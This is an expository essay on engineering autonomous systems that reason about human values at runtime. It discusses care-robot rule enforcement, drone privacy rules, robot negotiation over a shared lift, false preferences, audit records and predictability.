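*Values@Runtime* (Bennaceur, Hassett and colleagues, 2023) was an early step towards software that works with people's values. Its framework lets users state their values, monitors their behaviour, shows them where the two differ and recommends ways to align them. The paper uses a food shopping basket as an illustration. A user who says that she cares about animal welfare but buys the cheapest eggs might, for example, get a suggestion to buy free-range ones. She can ignore the suggestion if the software is wrong about her values. Software that acts on people's values has to be more reliable than software that gives advice, because a resident cannot ignore a drone that is filming her garden after it has misinterpreted her preferences.

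De Sanctis and colleagues built SLEEC@run.time, which adds a MAPE-K loop to the care robot to enforce its nine rules. For example, if a patient stops exercising, the monitor turns the robot's sensor data into a condition that appears in the rules, "the user is not exercising". The enforcer sends this condition to a program that runs the rules as an abstract state machine, a formal model that computes its next state from its current state and inputs. The program returns an obligation, such as showing the next exercise after a minute. The executor translates the obligation into tasks, which the robot performs instead of what it had planned. Engineers can upload revised rules without stopping the robot.

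To test the system, De Sanctis and colleagues generated 750 cases with random combinations of conditions and listed the obligations the rules required in each. The software produced the expected obligation every time. The process added 76.1 milliseconds on average and at most 104, a delay a patient would hardly notice.

In these tests, a small wheeled robot stood in for the care robot. A program supplied the conditions, so the results do not include perception errors, such as mistaking a patient who is catching her breath for one who has finished. The researchers also demonstrated one of the rules on a humanoid robot, but that prototype could not yet handle delays and deadlines. Physical tests can reveal problems that simulations miss. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* describes a robotic arm for catching space debris whose requirements seemed satisfactory in simulation until physical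 tests exposed the hardware's limits.

Even a perfect score on a physical robot would only show that the software followed its rules, and one of the published rules seems to contain a mistake. When a patient is ready to train and wants privacy, but the room is too warm to close the door, the robot should ask whether the door may stay open. Under a further exception, it should do nothing if it has not yet asked. The last applicable exception takes priority, so a robot that followed this wording would never ask. The researchers' code may state the condition correctly. But if they took both the model and the expected results from the printed wording, the software would still have passed all 750 tests.

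A rule can also be wrong because the world differs from what its writers imagined. *A Process to Enforce Ethical Requirements of Autonomous Systems at Runtime* (De Sanctis, Filippone and colleagues, 2026) describes such a rule for a firefighting drone. When a remote operator starts the drone's camera, it must sound an alarm. If a person is nearby, it must fly home instead, because a loud alarm would be antisocial. If the temperature is also above 35 degrees, which the rule treats as evidence of a fire, neither obligation applies. On a hot afternoon in Sicily with no fire, the drone could therefore keep filming a bystander without breaking the rule.

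The same paper explains that SLEEC rules reflect socially recognised values, not individual users' preferences. Experts elicit the rules in consultation with stakeholders and revise them until no known conflicts remain. Autili and colleagues instead propose a system that works with personal preferences, even when some are missing or in conflict. In their longer paper, De Sanctis and colleagues suggest that engineers could adapt the rules to individuals, and that a user might one day negotiate with the robot over an obligation, but they tested neither idea.

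Personal preferences could also make the rule set much larger. In tests with up to 1,200 clauses, the time to run the rules grew roughly with the square of the number of clauses, and reached about 0.3 seconds at around 300. Two clauses for each of 500 villagers would make 1,000, which would take more than three seconds if the trend held. De Sanctis and colleagues consider such large sets unlikely. Their assumption is reasonable if a group of experts writes the norms, but less so if every villager can add her own.

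Autili, De Sanctis and colleagues (2026), in *A Reference Architecture for Ethical-aware Autonomous Systems*, cover more of the agenda in a design called E-MAPE-K. They add ethical reasoning to every step of the MAPE-K loop, along with a component called the Ethic Connector, which manages people's ethical profiles, mediates decisions through negotiation and helps to explain them. They intend the design as a template for engineers and evaluated it through expert interviews and scenarios involving body sensor networks and assistive robots.

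Working through scenarios can show that a design lacks a necessary part, such as one that notices when a patient withdraws consent, but not how often the finished software would misunderstand her. Both domains also centre on people the system serves, most of whom can tell it what they want. The residents under a drone's flight path never chose to deal with it, and many would not know whom to tell about their wishes.

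### Two passengers and one lift

When preferences conflict, Autili and colleagues want the stakeholders' representatives to negotiate. A representative could be a person or software acting for someone. In *RobEthiChor*, Memon, Filippone and colleagues (2025) built a version for pairs of robots that both need the same thing, such as a lift.

In one example, two robots are pushing Alice and Bob in wheelchairs through an airport. Alice has injured her leg, and Bob is elderly and late for his flight. The lift holds only one of them at a time. Alice and Bob have each used an app to grade how important it is to give way to certain people. Alice's grades are 2 for elderly people, 3 for injured people and 5 for people in an emergency.

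Bob's robot asks to go first because he is elderly. Alice grades that reason 2 and her own injury 3, so her robot refuses and discloses the injury. Bob's robot also refuses and adds that he is about to miss his flight. His two reasons now total 2 + 5 = 7, so Alice's robot gives way. The robots reveal one fact at a time to disclose as little as possible. In tests with real robots, the pairs reached agreement in more than 73 per cent of the scenarios and took 0.67 seconds on average.

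Negotiation can therefore be fast enough for some decisions. But these robots negotiate by adding up grades, which puts age, injury and lateness on a single scale. Autili and colleagues want to avoid putting values such as privacy and sustainability on a single scale, so they would need a different way to decide when an offer is good enough. Finding one is probably the hardest part of the problem.

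Negotiation also leaves out anyone without a representative. A father with a pram may be waiting for the same lift, but he has no robot to negotiate for him. Around the wetland, an agency might represent the herons and an assembly might represent the villagers. But a male-dominated assembly could poorly represent women who go into the forest to be alone. Autili and colleagues recognise that the choice of participants, representatives and protocol affects whether the result is legitimate. They ask how to include people affected only indirectly without making adaptation too slow.

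One solution is to protect absent people with limits that the negotiators cannot trade away. For example, the agency and the biologists could agree on any flight except one that filmed the garden of someone without a representative. This seems the best reply to the objection, but it again requires engineers to settle an ethical question before the negotiation starts.

### Where law ends and preference begins

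If the robots at the lift cannot agree, Memon and colleagues have them fall back on what they call hard ethics, such as letting the first to arrive go first. Most people accept this custom, but it is not usually a law. If hard ethics includes widely accepted customs, somebody has to judge which customs are accepted widely enough to count.

Legal duties can be unclear too, like the drone operator's duty to minimise nuisance. If the software treats that duty as a preference, it may trade away something the law requires. If it treats the duty as an absolute limit, the drone may never take off. Even the four experts who reviewed the care robot's rules disagreed over whether an exception about consent expressed a legal requirement or the patient's autonomy.

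The engineers' best reply is that they can resolve most of these doubts before launch by adopting a strict reading. If a lawyer advised that flights within 80 metres of an occupied nest could count as avoidable nuisance, the engineers could forbid all such flights, including some that a court would have allowed. The drone would lose a few good pictures, but its software would never have to interpret the statute. This works as long as the strict reading leaves enough flights to choose from and the system cannot reclassify a legal limit as a preference when the limit becomes inconvenient.

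Staying within a clear legal limit does not make a flight acceptable. The low flight past the school in the breeding season was legal but scored only 1 out of 10 for keeping the animals calm.

### People who try to steer the system

A system that responds to feedback gives people a reason to give false feedback. In the airport example, passengers tell the app about their own condition. Unless somebody checked, a passenger who falsely claimed an emergency would get 5 from Alice's robot, enough to go ahead of her. The robot could check a claim about a late flight against the airline's schedule, but would struggle to check a claim about fear of crowds.

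M1 has a similar weakness. A poacher who lives near the wetland could object to every flight within 150 metres of his house, and the drone would stay away. A company that wanted low flights might also pay residents to withdraw their objections, and asking each household to confirm would not stop this.

Engineers can limit the damage from false preferences by verifying claims, restricting how much one household can change, and having a person review sudden shifts. People also manipulate fixed rules. A company that lobbies well needs to influence only one meeting before launch, and the result may last for years. A runtime system can correct a false preference once someone discovers it. However, residents can read and contest a fixed rule, while they may never notice a series of small updates.

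Autili and colleagues ask how a system can learn from feedback without enabling manipulation or violating privacy. These aims conflict. Requiring residents to prove their identity before objecting would stop some fraud, but a resident who fears the forest authorities might then say nothing.

### Records and responsibility

Autili and colleagues want the system to record the preferences, constraints and circumstances behind each change in its behaviour, so that it is accountable. An entry for the drone might read: "14:32. Climbed from 60 to 110 metres. Household 12 objects to flights below 100 metres (3 May). Height limit respected." If household 12 withdrew its objection in June and the drone still acted on it, an auditor can find the mistake. But the entry doesn't show whether 100 metres was high enough to respect the household's privacy.

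Such records also create a privacy problem. In the airport scenario, the robots destroy the passengers' information after the journey, which protects Alice and Bob but leaves little for an auditor to examine if Alice complains the next day. Replacing names with numbers would not help much in a village of 20 houses, where everyone could guess which household had stopped the survey.

Designers may also use the system's autonomy as an excuse. If a flight harms someone, they might claim that they only built the slots for ethical preferences and that other people filled them. The IEEE and ACM professional code of ethics describes the responsibilities of software engineers. *Towards a code of ethics for autonomous and self-adaptive systems* (2020) proposes new principles to extend it, because computing systems increasingly make decisions autonomously.

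But the designers remain responsible for the meta-requirement. Suppose a family moves into a house in June, and the drone films their garden in July because M1 schedules the next round of questions for October. The software followed M1, but the designers chose to ask every six months and could have told the operator to check for new residents. With good records, the harm may be easier to trace to this choice than to a fixed rule whose origin nobody wrote down.

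Responsibility could also shift to the stakeholders, which seems harder to prevent. Alice can enter her grades once and reuse them in other places. If she lets Bob go first and then misses her own flight, the company could argue that its robot only followed her wishes. But she may have chosen that grade months earlier, while imagining someone with a heart attack, and entering it doesn't mean she accepted every consequence the software derives from it.

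### Knowing what the drone will do

A resident may care less about the exact rule than about knowing what to expect. She can decide where to sunbathe if the drone always stays at least 100 metres from houses, but if its route depends on the season, her neighbours' objections and the latest negotiation, she cannot tell whether it will pass over her garden tomorrow. The women at Corbett sang more quietly because they did not know who might be watching, and a camera that kept changing its behaviour could add to that uncertainty.

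Engineers can offer guarantees about a system without predicting everything it does. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* describes a simulated warehouse competition in which robots have to adapt to changing tasks. A monitoring program checks one property, that a robot hanging from a gantry keeps a safe distance from a human worker. The report also describes a domestic robot whose users can create new behaviours, with support for verifying them. Similarly, engineers could guarantee that the drone will never film within 50 metres of a house and let it adapt in other respects. Each guarantee makes the drone more predictable but removes some of the flexibility that runtime reasoning is meant to provide.

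A better compromise may be to adapt more slowly. Runtime covers the whole time the system operates, so the drone does not have to settle preferences in mid-flight. SLEEC@run.time already lets people revise the rules and upload them to a running system. The operator could collect objections during the day, review the conflicts in the evening and publish the next day's routes, so residents would know the plan each morning. The software would need to make an ethical choice during a flight only when something unexpected happened. If the drone found storks on the school roof at noon, it could keep its distance until the evening, when the operator would have time to call the people next door.
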